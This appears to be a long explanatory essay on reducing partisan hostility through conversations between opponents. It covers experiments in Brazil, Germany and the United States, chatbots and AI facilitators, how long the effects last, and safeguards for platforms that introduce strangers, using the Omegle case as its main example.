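Relying on volunteers is expensive because most of the advertising reaches people who decline, and volunteers' hostility falls less than paid participants' does. In Blattner and Rasocha's simulations, moderate payments therefore reduced hostility more than volunteering did at every budget. Volunteering outperformed only payments above 120 reais, a result that relies on extrapolation because the experiment didn't offer that much.

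The advertising figure comes from recruiting for a paid survey with an innocuous title. An advertisement that openly asked for volunteers to talk politics might get fewer responses, but the people who responded might be much more likely to follow through. In that case, recruiting volunteers would cost less than the simulations suggest.

Aiming advertisements at hostile people made both paid and unpaid programmes more effective. Hostile people are less likely to agree to a meeting for any given payment, but those who do agree change more. If each hostile volunteer changes twice as much as a mild one, advertising to hostile people produces more change as long as they are more than half as likely as mild people to agree. An organiser would first have to identify them. The researchers could use a survey, but a platform would have to guess from what people like and share, and might then use the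 guesses for other purposes.

Even at a low cost per person, conversations are hard to fund on a national scale. The simulations cover 94 million Brazilian adults and budgets of up to 500 million reais. Each participant costs at least 34 reais (16 in payment and at least 18 in advertising), so the largest budget would reach at most 16% of those adults once.

### Changing expectations first

Blattner and Rasocha made a video of about three minutes with More in Common, a non-profit organisation. They wanted to give viewers some of the benefit of talking to an opponent without arranging a conversation. The video showed people before and after they had talked to an opponent, and told viewers how such conversations usually go and how much the two sides have in common.

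Hostility fell by 0.25 SD right after the video. The researchers call its effects similar to those of the conversation, but the conversation had a larger effect, moving the thermometer by over 0.4 SD. The video, however, takes a tenth of the time and doesn't need a partner. It also reduced hostility, though by less, among people who wanted more than 104 reais to have a conversation. The researchers haven't yet published separate results on how quickly the video's effect fades.

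In a feed, such a video would be a first-person account of meeting the other side. For example, Dana could watch another driver explain that he expected a lecture from a cyclist and ended up talking about his knees. However, the participants in the experiment were paid to watch and had to pass questions about the content, while someone scrolling through a feed could swipe the video away after two seconds. A platform would also need some real conversations to draw testimonials from before it could advertise them.

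Practising with a chatbot could make people more willing to meet an opponent. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, some participants spent five minutes questioning a chatbot about immigration while it posed as an opponent, and others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Everyone then chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes thinking about death. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but the true effect could be very small.

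The invitation to meet a real opponent would probably have to come soon after the rehearsal with a simulated one. In a separate experiment with Democrats, a five-minute chat with a simulated Republican raised warmth towards Republicans by almost 10 points, but a week later the gain was only about one point and no longer statistically significant. Nobody tested whether the greater willingness to meet a real opponent lasted longer.

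A chatbot posing as a Republican still gives users a machine's description of Republicans, even though it speaks in the first person. The researchers tested two such chatbots on environmental questions and found both more extreme than the partisans they represented. Democrats' beliefs about Republicans still became more accurate after they talked to the Republican chatbot, because those beliefs had been less accurate than the chatbot's portrayal.

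### Making opponents into teammates

Tango, an online quiz developed in the laboratory of the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, pairs a Democrat with a Republican. The two work out their answers together by text chat, without being asked to discuss their differences. Harvard Gazette's *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal* (2025) gives examples of questions about the main characters of *Stranger Things*, whom Democrats are more likely to know, and the family in *Duck Dynasty*, whom Republicans are more likely to know.

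Later questions deal with facts that are awkward for one side. People on the left more often know that immigrants in the United States commit relatively few crimes, while people on the right more often know that assault-style weapons account for relatively few gun deaths. By then, the partners have had some practice at winning points together.

The scoring rewards teammates for being different. Suppose a round has ten questions, five suited to each side, and players know the answers to 80% of their own side's questions and 40% of the other side's. Two Democrats who know the same things will get six right on average. A mixed pair will get eight if each trusts the other on the questions the other knows better. Brazilians mostly wanted respect from an opponent, and a teammate who needs your answers has a good reason to treat you with respect.

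*Defusing political animosity in the United States with a cooperative online quiz* (Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025) tested the game in five experiments with 4,493 people. Playing for an hour with a partner from the other party made people warmer towards that party and fairer when dividing money, and some effects lasted up to four months. The project's summary (Tango, 2024) reports an average gain in warmth of 9 points and equates it with reversing about 15 years of growing polarization. Slides from the same month, *Building a Bigger Us* (Greene, 2024), equate 9 points with about 19 years. The conversions to years are evidently imprecise, so the gain in points is a better guide.

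Players also say they enjoy the game. Greene reports a median rating of 10 out of 10 in the trials. In August 2024, new students at a Cornell University business school played for twenty minutes and gave it a median rating of 9. Afterwards, 73% of those in politically mixed pairs offered their partner their name and email address, compared with 60% of those in pairs who shared a political outlook. In 46% of the mixed pairs, both partners offered their details.

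The Cornell test also gives a reason to think the opponent matters less than the game. Playing raised students' interest in getting to know people with opposing views by 3.3 points out of 100, and the gain didn't depend on whether their partner was an opponent. But the partner did affect how far students thought both liberals and conservatives make valid points, which rose by 7.4 points in mixed pairs and 4.9 points overall.

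The table compares the four approaches. The samples and measures differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Approach | Length | Effect straight afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid conversation in Brazil | 30 minutes or more | Thermometer gap down by 0.4 SD | Smaller, but still present after three months |
| Testimonial video in Brazil | About 3 minutes | Hostility down by 0.25 SD | No separate results yet |
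| Chatbot posing as a Republican, for Democrats | 5 minutes | Almost 10 points warmer | About 1 point after a week, not significant |
| Tango in the United States | About an hour | About 9 points warmer | Some effects present for up to four months |

### Coming back without being paid

A product that pays nothing can count only on people who would talk to an opponent for free or even pay to do so. The share of such people therefore matters more than the average price of 45 reais, and Blattner and Rasocha describe that share as small. These volunteers also have the least to gain. A system that learned only from their reactions would have little information about everyone else.

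People who like a conversation could still come back for another. After the Brazilian conversations, 81% of participants said they were at least somewhat interested in meeting their partner again, but only 35% said they were very interested. Saying "somewhat interested" doesn't commit anyone to a meeting, and people may say it to be polite about someone they have just met.

How long people talked is better evidence. More than 40% of those assigned to a conversation talked for over an hour, although they needed to talk for only 30 minutes to be paid. Leaving a friendly conversation can be awkward, but so many people probably wouldn't have stayed that long only for the money.

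The researchers also report that having a conversation lowered the price people wanted for another one, especially among the most hostile and avoidant. Before the experiment, people wanted more for a second conversation than for a first, so the researchers compared each participant's later price with the price they had originally set for a second. Suppose someone asks for 45 reais for a first conversation and 55 for a second, then asks for 48 after having the first. That counts as a fall of 7 reais, even though 48 is more than the original 45. The comparison is a fair way to isolate the effect of talking, but it doesn't show that people would have a second conversation for less than they wanted for the first.

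Tango's ratings have a similar weakness. One player whom Greene quotes called it possibly the coolest experiment "out of my 11,000 total". This person was comparing Tango with other research studies, while an unpaid version would have to compete with TikTok. The Cornell students played because their school asked them to, and they had a practical reason to swap addresses with future classmates. More than 1,000 new Harvard students played at orientation in 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Joshua D. Greene picked for civil discourse professorship*. Universities can evidently supply players, but this is weak evidence of how many people would open the game on a free evening.

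Someone who wants to play may also have no partner, because both players have to be online at once. In January 2026, people who signed up on the website had to wait for a message saying when a live partner would be available, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division?* (2026). Greene's team is working on a free version that people can play immediately.

Matching players with opponents as they arrive would require many visitors. Suppose 240 people visit at random times over twelve hours, half from each side. Ten people an hour then arrive from each side, and a player who finds nobody waiting will wait six minutes on average for an opponent. With 24 visitors, the average wait is an hour. The team also hopes to run fixed game nights, which would solve this by bringing everyone at the same time, but people would have to remember to come.

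A platform could test whether people want to keep meeting opponents by paying them for a first conversation or game and offering a second without pay. The number who turned up for the second, and then for a third, would be a better measure of their interest than any rating out of ten.

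## What a conversation between opponents changes

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that direct contact between people from different groups can reduce their prejudice under the right conditions. Researchers call this the contact hypothesis.

Allport set four conditions. The groups should have equal status in the situation, even if they don't have it elsewhere. They should share a goal and have to cooperate to reach it. An authority, a law or local custom should also support the contact. Dana and the nurse would meet all four conditions if the town asked them to redesign a dangerous junction together, but they would have equal status at best if they only replied to each other under the clip of the red light.

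### Why the estimates shrank

In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that contact was associated with 0.43 SD less prejudice on average. Allport's conditions seemed to help, but contact worked without them too. However, many of these studies weren't experiments, and tolerant people may seek out more contact. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore included only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. There were 27, with an average reduction in prejudice of 0.39 SD.

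That figure is probably too high as well. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and if they measured ten attitudes, they can emphasize the two that changed. Only three of the 27 studies had an analysis plan written in advance, and their average effect was 0.016 SD.

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) gets around this by starting from public registries, where researchers record their plans before they have results. Matt Lowe, an economist at the University of British Columbia, collected the results of 41 registered experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as their main ones.

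Contact improved those outcomes by 0.08 SD on average, which is like raising the share of people who would welcome an outgroup neighbour from 50% to 54%. This figure comes from experiments that isolated contact, for example by comparing players on mixed and unmixed sports teams. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13 SD compared with no programme.

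Allport's conditions apparently help but are not sufficient. The average was slightly smaller across the 14 in-person experiments that met all of them, but in experiments that vary one condition at a time, that condition usually helps. When Lowe organised cricket leagues in India, men who shared a team with players from other castes treated other castes better afterwards, while playing against them seemed to do slight harm. In Mexico, supporters of opposing parties spent ten minutes on a joint task, and the gains lasted only if both had been told that their answers counted equally.

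### Liking the person but not the group

Contact changes how people treat those they have met more than how they see the rest of the group. In the few experiments that measured both, the effect on the wider group was smaller by 0.14 to 0.20 SD.

In a football experiment in Iraq, Salma Mousa placed Christian players on either all-Christian teams or teams with some Muslims. Six months after the league ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But Mousa detected no effect on whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul, went to a mixed social event or donated to a mixed charity.

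Dana could likewise become fond of the nurse and decide that she isn't like other cyclists. Lowe and three colleagues tested a possible remedy in India by having Hindus work with either the same Muslim for six days or a different Muslim each day. Working with the same person created more social and economic ties. Only those who met several Muslims revised their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed how it behaved towards them. So a system meant to produce friendships should probably bring Dana back to the nurse, while one meant to correct her beliefs about cyclists should introduce her to several.

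Living among many members of another group may do more. *Intergroup Contact And Its Effects On Discriminatory Attitudes* (2025) examines an Indian slum relocation programme that assigned homes at random. Residents with more neighbours from other castes trusted other castes more, were more supportive of marriage between castes, and were more likely to think that caste injustice was growing. The last result suggests that residents may have learned about their neighbours' grievances, which a feed ranked by opponents' approval would tend to leave out.

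### When contact fails or backfires

Long contact can also achieve very little. Hungarian schools seated pupils at random, which gave Roma and non-Roma children several hundred hours together. Researchers studying over two thousand of the pupils detected no effect on discrimination or friendship. A vocational course in Afghanistan brought locals and migrants together for more than three hundred hours and didn't change the locals' attitudes or behaviour. In the Norwegian army, soldiers who shared rooms with ethnic minorities for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but not of immigration's effect on the country.

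Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programmes would do harm, even with Allport's conditions in place. In Lebanon, a twelve-week support programme put Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in mixed or separate classes. Those from mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks later, but they were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. At a youth camp in India, boys whose teams had more members of the other religion became 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from that religion.

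In both cases, the dominant group accounted for the decline. Its members may have felt they had had enough contact. If so, a recommender system that kept filling Dana's week with cyclists could make her lose interest, even if she enjoyed every conversation. The camp result needs some care, though, because it comes from comparing mixed teams, some 20% Muslim and others 50%. Campers of both religions improved compared with boys who stayed at home, and they still had their new friendships a year later.

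### Three tests with political opponents

Lowe found that contact had much larger effects online, by about 0.25 SD, and six of his seven online experiments brought together political opponents. Party supporters differ from castes or religious groups in ways that might make contact easier.

Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), in *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, studied the 2018 round of Germany Talks. People who go through with a meeting are probably friendlier to begin with than people who don't, so the researchers looked at people who had accepted a proposed partner before the partner answered. Whether these people had a meeting depended on the partner's answer. The researchers compared those whose partners said yes with those whose partners said no. They also adjusted for the information in the introductory email, since it might have led some partners to say no.

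Among the 748 first accepters whose proposed partner mostly disagreed with them, those whose partner accepted were 0.27 SD less affectively polarized a week after the official meeting day. Their opinion of other people in general was also about 0.20 SD better. Their political views didn't move towards their partner's. About 13% of the pairs who accepted each other never met, so the effect of actually meeting on polarization was probably nearer 0.31 SD (0.27 ÷ 0.87).

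The software couldn't always find an opponent within 20 kilometres. *The Effects of Face-To-Face Conversations on Polarization* (Heuser and Stötzer, 2022), an earlier draft, reports that 54% of matched participants got a partner who agreed with them on at least four of the seven questions. Meeting such a partner made people's political views more extreme, by 0.15 SD in the 2023 version. When a matching system runs out of opponents, it might therefore be better to ask people to wait than to match them with the nearest available person.

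The second test used DiscussIt, a phone app that a team at Duke University built for the study. *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, by Combs, Tierney and colleagues, reports the results. In early 2020, the researchers invited Democrats and Republicans to try the app, and the invitation did not mention politics. The app gave each user a gender-neutral pseudonym, paired them with someone from the other party, and assigned them either immigration or gun control to discuss. Users who wrote 14 thoughtful replies within a week received a payment.

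The control group wrote an essay on the same question, so any difference had to come from the other person and not just from thinking about the issue. Several days later, in a survey that appeared to be about health, people who had chatted were 0.22 SD less polarized than those who had written essays. That measure combines opinions on the issue with feelings about the parties. The effect on feelings alone was 0.14 SD and wasn't statistically significant.

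In the third test, *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022), Americans talked by video with a political opponent for about twelve minutes about their idea of a perfect day. Only half were told that their partner was an opponent. Those who were told felt 9 points warmer towards the other party's voters afterwards than those who weren't, but the difference was gone after three months.

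A second experiment repeated the perfect-day conversation and added two political ones. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the other party. Neither political topic had a significant effect on warmth.

| Conversation | Comparison group | Less hostility towards opponents | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany Talks, in person | Partner declined to meet | 0.27 SD | About a week later |
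| DiscussIt, by text | Wrote an essay | 0.14 SD, not significant | Several days later |
| Perfect day, by video | Same conversation, partner's party not disclosed | 0.34 SD and 0.41 SD in two experiments | Immediately |
| Political parties, by video | Perfect day, partner's party not disclosed | Not significant | Immediately |

The German figure includes any benefit of chatting with a pleasant stranger, but the perfect-day figures exclude it because the comparison group had such a chat too.

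Although participants felt warmer toward their opponents, Santoro and Broockman found no reliable change in any of nine related outcomes, including support for bipartisanship and willingness to vote against a politician of one's own party who breaks democratic norms.

### Does the topic matter?

There is now a good deal of evidence against keeping politics out of the conversation, although Santoro and Broockman's results suggest doing so. Germans in the 2018 event discussed the questions they disagreed on, and according to Heuser and Stötzer, opponents met for about half an hour longer than like-minded pairs. Braghieri and colleagues found that video conversations about policy-relevant facts reduced affective polarization too.

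In *The Role of Topic Choice in Cross-Partisan Conversation*, Houghton, Cooney and Watts (2026) randomly assigned topics to Democrats and Republicans who talked by video. The ten topics, chosen from a pool of 174, varied in how political and how contentious they were. Conversations went better on some topics than on others, but how political a topic was didn't predict how well they went. The assigned topic accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in results.

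Santoro and Broockman's second experiment had only 338 people across four kinds of conversation, so it may have missed moderate effects. Its questions were also unusual. Asking people to praise their own party invites a speech, and those who got this question felt much less listened to (by 0.67 SD) than the comparison group. Houghton and colleagues found that conversations went better when people felt their partner listened well and took their perspective. This is only a correlation, and people who warmed to their partner may remember them as a good listener. Still, both results suggest that Dana and the nurse could safely talk about the bicycle lane if the opening question gave each a reason to listen. "What is the worst part of your trip to work?" would probably work better than "Why do you support the cyclists?"

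### Text, video or a table in a café

No study in Lowe's collection randomly assigned people to meet online or in person, so the larger online effects could have several causes. People may be less anxious when they meet online. Participants in online experiments may also find it easier to guess which answers the researchers hope for. Nearly all the online experiments concerned party politics, so the difference may have more to do with the groups involved than with meeting online.

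In-person meetings between supporters of opposing parties seem to reduce hostility. In 2019, Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula brought together more than 500 Democrats and Republicans around Philadelphia. They report in The Fulcrum, an American news site, that partisan hostility fell by almost 20%. Participants first read an article about how much the parties' supporters have in common, which may have contributed to the drop. When Germany Talks moved to video calls in 2021, another team again found less affective polarization and no convergence of views. A platform therefore has little reason to require people to meet in person, and with video calls it can match users with the best partner in the country instead of the best one within 20 kilometres.

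There is less evidence on whether real names matter. DiscussIt's users had useful conversations under pseudonyms, but they never met under their real names, so the two can't be compared. Knowing the partner's group may matter more. DiscussIt correctly told some users their partner's party and told others nothing. The effect on feelings was 0.21 SD with the correct label and 0.05 SD without one, although the groups were too small to establish a difference. In Santoro and Broockman's experiments, the whole measured effect came from knowing that the partner was an opponent.

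This makes sense if people have to see a pleasant stranger as a member of the group before their opinion of the group can improve. If Dana and the nurse had talked about their teenagers for half an hour and never mentioned bicycles, Dana would have enjoyed the chat but learned nothing about cyclists. An introduction can start with what two people share, as some matching systems do, but it has to mention the difference at some point.

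### Guided and unguided conversations

Most of the conversations above had no moderator. The best evidence that guiding a conversation helps comes from canvassing. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to homes in Florida to talk about transgender people and encourage residents to take their perspective, while other residents got a conversation about recycling. The conversations about transgender people increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and the effects in later experiments were about half that size. Lowe reanalysed the data and found that whether the canvasser was transgender made a difference of about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and no detectable difference later.

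So a well-planned conversation with a canvasser who wasn't transgender did nearly as much as one with a transgender canvasser. This casts some doubt on the idea that direct contact is what counts, since an outsider gives a second-hand account, even if a sympathetic one. Most contact programmes may leave people to draw their own conclusions, while the canvassers asked them to think the matter through.

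Guided group events are harder to judge. The Minnesota Council of Churches has run over 300 three-hour conversations with trained facilitators, and participants report more empathy afterwards for people they disagree with, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Deep Dialogue Works*. But the evaluation compared the same people before and after, with no control group, and it had matching surveys for only 259 of roughly 750 participants. The one part the researchers randomised, a nine-minute video shown beforehand, made no significant difference.

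In America in One Room, a three-day deliberation held in 2019, participants moved away from the most polarizing proposals of both left and right, while the control group's positions barely changed, according to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's education site. Unguided conversations in Germany had no such effect on opinions. But three days of organized discussion probably suit a citizens' assembly better than an app.

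### Software that helps during the conversation

Trained facilitators are scarce, and software can do part of their work. In an early test, *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues had Americans with opposing views on gun policy chat online. Before someone sent a message, a language model suggested ways to rephrase it so that the other person would feel better understood. The sender could accept a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The suggestions led participants to rate their conversations more highly and made them more willing to give opponents a fair hearing, without changing their views on policy.

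Sway, a chat platform developed by the philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella, now brings together students who disagree, outside the laboratory. An instructor picks a controversial statement, students rate how far they agree, and Sway pairs those who differ, according to Bowdoin's *Dialogue Resources for Faculty*. Students choose a display name and can stay anonymous. An AI facilitator called Guide joins every chat to ask hard questions, supply information and ease tension. When a student's message seems likely to derail the discussion, Sway suggests more constructive wording that preserves the argument.

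Heterodox Academy (2026), the American academic network that supports Sway, reports that more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used it. *Facilitating Constructive Disagreement at Scale*, also from Heterodox Academy, reports more than 14,000 one-to-one conversations since summer 2024. The network's case study for teachers reports significant shifts in openness and understanding.

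These are the developers' own before-and-after figures. The students were also taking a course, and a good seminar on abortion might have made them more open without any software. An experiment could show what the software adds by giving Guide to half of the pairs and having the other half talk without it.

A larger study is coming, but it won't fully answer that question. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A FIPSE-Funded National Initiative*, teams of three teachers from each of 125 institutions will learn to build civil discourse into required courses, with Sway as the platform. The three-year study should reach many thousands of students. It is designed to evaluate the teacher training, so if students improve, Sway will be only one possible reason.

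Help from software also has a drawback that the experiments haven't measured. If Dana knows that a program may have softened the nurse's messages, she can't tell how much of the courtesy is the nurse's. Suggestions that the sender can refuse are less of a problem than automatic rewriting, because the nurse at least chose to be polite.

### Do the effects last?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team compared its results with an average shift of 5.4 points, a figure from a 2025 paper by the political scientists Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood. *Why Depolarization is Hard* reviews 77 ways of reducing hostility between American parties, from 25 studies, ranging from correcting false beliefs about opponents to encouraging conversations with them.

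Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two. The researchers then ran two experiments of their own, one giving 3,500 people several treatments at once and the other giving over 5,000 people repeated doses. Neither produced significantly larger or longer-lasting effects. The review concludes that such treatments are useful for studying polarization but are not, "on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, 2025).

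Most of those treatments were much slighter than a conversation, and the researchers consider real dialogue the most effective tool available, but its effects don't always last. The 9-point effect Santoro and Broockman found had vanished after three months. Braghieri and colleagues still found a significant reduction in affective polarization after three months, in a follow-up survey that disguised its purpose. The Brazilian conversations also had a detectable effect after three months. All three studies used video calls between strangers, so the medium can't explain the difference. Braghieri and colleagues found larger reductions after more emotionally engaged conversations, and Santoro and Broockman's participants may not have remembered much from twelve minutes of talking about a perfect day.

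Fading would matter less if people kept meeting. Suppose a conversation raises warmth by 5.4 points and three-quarters of the gain disappears each week. After two weeks, about 0.3 points remain. But if a new conversation every week restored the full 5.4 points, the average gain over time would be about 2.9 points. This is compatible with the finding that repeated doses don't add up, because each conversation would only restore the gain, not increase it. However, people would have to talk to an opponent every week, and the Lebanese and Indian results suggest that some would tire of it.

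Some people already have many such conversations. *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* argues that canvassing voters can make activists less hostile to the other side, because they keep hearing other people's perspectives. But activists have a cause to keep them going, which Dana lacks.

An effect can also last through friendship, which doesn't depend on an organiser. The Iraqi footballers were still training together after six months. Asking Dana to rate cyclists in general on a feeling thermometer would miss most of the value of her having a friend who cycles, and the help they might give each other if the dispute in town became hostile.

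### Do they reach enough people?

Few people who are invited to talk with an opponent end up doing so. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 4,506 people received an invitation, 986 entered the online waiting room, and 478 had a conversation. Some of the rest lost interest, and others presumably had no available partner or ran into technical trouble.

Re-ranking a feed reaches everyone who uses it. The re-ranked feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by an estimated 1.5 points. If a conversation raised warmth by 9 points and the effect never faded, one user in six would need to have such a conversation to produce the same average change. If one user in a hundred had one, the average would change by 0.09 points.

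That calculation assumes that conversations affect only the people who take part. Psychologists have found that people's attitudes toward another group can also improve when they know that a member of their own group has a close friend in it, which they call the extended contact effect. Experiments that assign individuals to a conversation or a control group tend not to measure this effect, and they underestimate the benefit of talking if it spreads to the control group.

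A project in Nigeria comes closer to testing whole communities. In ten communities with conflicts between farmers and herders, the aid organisation Mercy Corps set up mixed committees with money to spend on projects such as boreholes, held public forums and trained or supported local mediators for 18 months. Five other communities, chosen at random, got nothing. Attitudes and physical security improved in the ten, and herders visited the farmers' markets more often, even though most residents had never taken part in the programme. The researchers think that seeing the two groups work together changed what people considered normal, but the programme had many parts, and fifteen communities are a small sample.

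Westwood argues that efforts aimed at individuals face an "unending tide" as long as politics and the media reward outrage. Dana, for example, goes back to a feed full of red lights after a good half-hour with the nurse. None of these experiments combined introductions with a re-ranked feed. A platform could do both, and a calmer feed might make a conversation's effects last longer.

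## Protecting people who are introduced to strangers

A re-ranked feed is unlikely to do worse than show a user an unpleasant post, but a system that introduces people could put that user on a video call with someone who means them harm. The chat site Omegle exposed its users to that risk for 14 years.

### What went wrong on Omegle

Leif K-Brooks launched Omegle in 2009, aged 18, with the slogan "Talk to Strangers!" Visitors chose text or, from 2010, video, and didn't have to register. The site connected them to another visitor, either at random or because both had named the same interest. *What the Omegle Shutdown Means for Section 230* (Jurecic and Pompilio, 2023) reports that monthly visits rose from about 34 million in January 2020 to 70.6 million in January 2023. K-Brooks said people came to explore foreign cultures, get impartial advice and feel less lonely, according to *Omegle, the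 anonymous video chat site, shuts down after 14 years*. Many also came for sex, so the traffic doesn't show how many wanted a conversation.

In 2014, Omegle paired an 11-year-old girl, whom court papers call A.M., with a Canadian man who was nearly 40. He persuaded her to give him her contact details, blackmailed her into sending him sexual images for three years, and made her go back to Omegle to find other children. In 2021, a court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison.

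A.M. sued Omegle that same year. Section 230, an American law, protects websites from most civil claims over what their users say or post. Her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, argued that the harm began when Omegle itself paired a child with an adult, before either user had typed a word. Judge Michael Mosman let the claim proceed. The two sides settled in November 2023 without a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to A.M.'s lawyer, the settlement required Omegle to close, and it closed on 8 November.

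The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the argument could apply to any system that introduces people. A platform can less easily blame users for an introduction than for a cruel post, because the platform itself made the introduction.

K-Brooks wrote in his farewell note that running Omegle was "no longer sustainable, financially nor psychologically". He compared closing it to closing Central Park because crimes happen there. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com LLC*, Mosman had compared Omegle to a hotel that randomly assigns guests to shared rooms without asking their ages. The hotel is the better comparison because Omegle, unlike Central Park, chose whom its users met. A week later K-Brooks added a line thanking A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle" as part of the settlement, according to BBC's *Omegle*.

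He also defended his moderation, which he said included "state-of-the-art AI" (quoted in Techdirt's *Omegle Shuts Down After Facing Ruinous Lawsuits*). But Omegle had told Australia's online safety regulator that it employed three moderators for video and one for text, with up to 40,000 people online at once (eSafety's *Statement on video chat service Omegle shutting down*). That could mean 20,000 simultaneous conversations, or 5,000 per moderator even if all four were on duty. A moderator who looked at each conversation for five seconds would need about seven hours to get through them.

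### Safeguards and what they cost

An age check would be the first safeguard a user meets. By 2022, Omegle's front page displayed "18+", and earlier versions had allowed children of 13 with a parent's supervision, but the site did not check users' ages or whether a parent was supervising. Mosman suggested that Omegle could have verified ages and barred minors, kept minors and adults apart, or monitored users more closely.

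Checking ages or identities reduces privacy, especially in a system that introduces people who disagree, which might store their names beside their views on abortion. An outside company can do the check and pass on only the result. Reddit prefers this arrangement for confirming that users are human. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Reddit says the outside company won't learn a person's username and Reddit won't learn their identity. Some people will still refuse. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reports that Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, wrote that he didn't know how to persuade its users "or even lurkers" to accept face scans. No one knows how many people a check would deter from signing up.

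K-Brooks called anonymity a basic safety feature, while A.M. said in the complaint that it made predators less afraid of getting caught. Both can be right, because Dana is safer if the nurse doesn't know her surname, and the nurse is safer if the operator can trace Dana. Omegle kept its users anonymous to each other, and because it didn't register them, it mostly couldn't identify them either.

Consent is another protection. Omegle's users agreed to meet strangers but did not approve each match. My Country Talks asks each person separately whether they accept a proposed partner, which makes conversations less spontaneous, because someone who wants to talk on Tuesday may not hear back until Friday. People can also consent to the medium. Mosman considered video more intimate than text, and thought one-on-one calls left more room for coercion than group exchanges that don't happen live. A pair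 could start by text and switch to video if both want to.

People can also lie to get a match. At least one white supremacist entered interests associated with the Democratic Party so that Omegle would pair him with left-wing users to harass. Any system that matches people by their differences can be abused in the same way, and asking for consent doesn't help if the profile is false.

Once two people are talking, the system can limit what they learn about each other. A.M.'s abuser needed her contact details to reach her without Omegle. A platform could block phone numbers and addresses in text until both people choose to swap them after the conversation, although it can't easily stop someone from saying a number aloud. A permanent block would prevent friendships, and nearly half of the mixed pairs in Tango's Cornell test wanted to exchange details. Some useful disclosures are also risky.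 The nurse's story about cycling home alone after night shifts makes her worth listening to, but it would also help a stalker.

Users need a way to report problems. If a video call was not recorded, a moderator has only the participants' conflicting accounts. The platform could keep an encrypted recording of the last few minutes of each call and open it only after a report, but people may speak less freely if they know they are being recorded.

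Users who disagree may also report each other for their opinions. Suppose one user in a hundred is abusive, and partners report abusive users after 30% of conversations and everyone else after 2%. If the system suspends anyone who gets at least two reports in five conversations, then among 10,000 users it would suspend about 47 of the 100 abusive ones and 38 innocent people. Someone would have to review each case before making the suspension permanent, which would take more than four moderators.

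People should be able to leave a conversation easily at any point. Chatroulette, a similar site that is still running, lets either person move on to someone new whenever they like. Paid programmes make leaving harder. The Brazilian participants had to talk for 30 minutes to earn their money, which gave anyone facing insults a reason to stay. A programme could pay people in full if they left early and explained why, and accept that a few would abuse the offer.

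Excluding abusers works only if they can't come back. A site without registration has little to ban, but a site can make bans last by tying each account to one verified person. This also stops wrongly banned people from starting again, so the site needs an appeals process. Even a lasting ban covers only one site. After Omegle closed, people could go to OmeTV, which also pairs strangers at random and asked users to confirm their age by ticking a box.

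### Who has to do the explaining

A system could have all these safeguards and still treat some users badly. Suppose the dispute in Dana's town is about a mosque, and 950 non-Muslims and 50 Muslims sign up. For every non-Muslim to have one conversation with a Muslim, each Muslim would need to have 19. Many of those conversations would involve the same questions, and in some the other person would politely doubt that Muslims belong in the town, without breaking any rules. Critics object that contact programmes ask members of targeted minorities to educate or reassure people who are hostile to them, and then count it as a success when those people feel better.

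Applying the research on contact could increase the risk to minority members. Hostile people changed most in the Brazilian experiment, so a system built to reduce hostility as fast as possible would select them and introduce them to members of the minority.

One response is to change who does the talking. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo et al., 2026) reviews studies in which taking the other side's perspective improved the attitudes of dominant-group members but did little or nothing for members of non-dominant groups. Giving their own perspective helped the non-dominant groups more consistently. This supports a format in which the Muslim partner speaks first, on a subject of their choice, and the other person listens. But those studies measured attitudes towards the other group, and someone can come to like the majority better and still be exhausted by explaining things to it.

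A recommender could also let people opt in by topic. A Muslim cyclist might gladly discuss bicycle lanes but refuse to discuss religion. The assigned topic made little difference in Houghton and colleagues' experiment, so excluding some topics probably wouldn't make the conversations much worse, but it would make them fewer. If 15 of the 50 Muslims opt in to talking about the mosque, and each has one conversation a month, it would take more than five years to reach all 950 non-Muslims.

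The system could also weigh how each side would probably experience the meeting. Suppose it predicts that Karl, who is hostile, would rate a conversation with Amina at +8 on a scale from −10 to +10, and that she would rate it at −3. If Dana talked with Amina instead, Dana would rate the conversation at +3 and Amina would rate it at +1. A system that adds the two scores picks Karl (5 against 4), while one that compares the lower score from each pair picks Dana (+1 against −3). The second rule protects Amina, but it makes Karl, who may have the most to learn, wait longest.

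Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and the closest evidence is mixed. In Brazil, having a hostile partner didn't ruin conversations between people on the left and right, but they were talking as equals. A minority member facing someone who wants them gone is in a different position.

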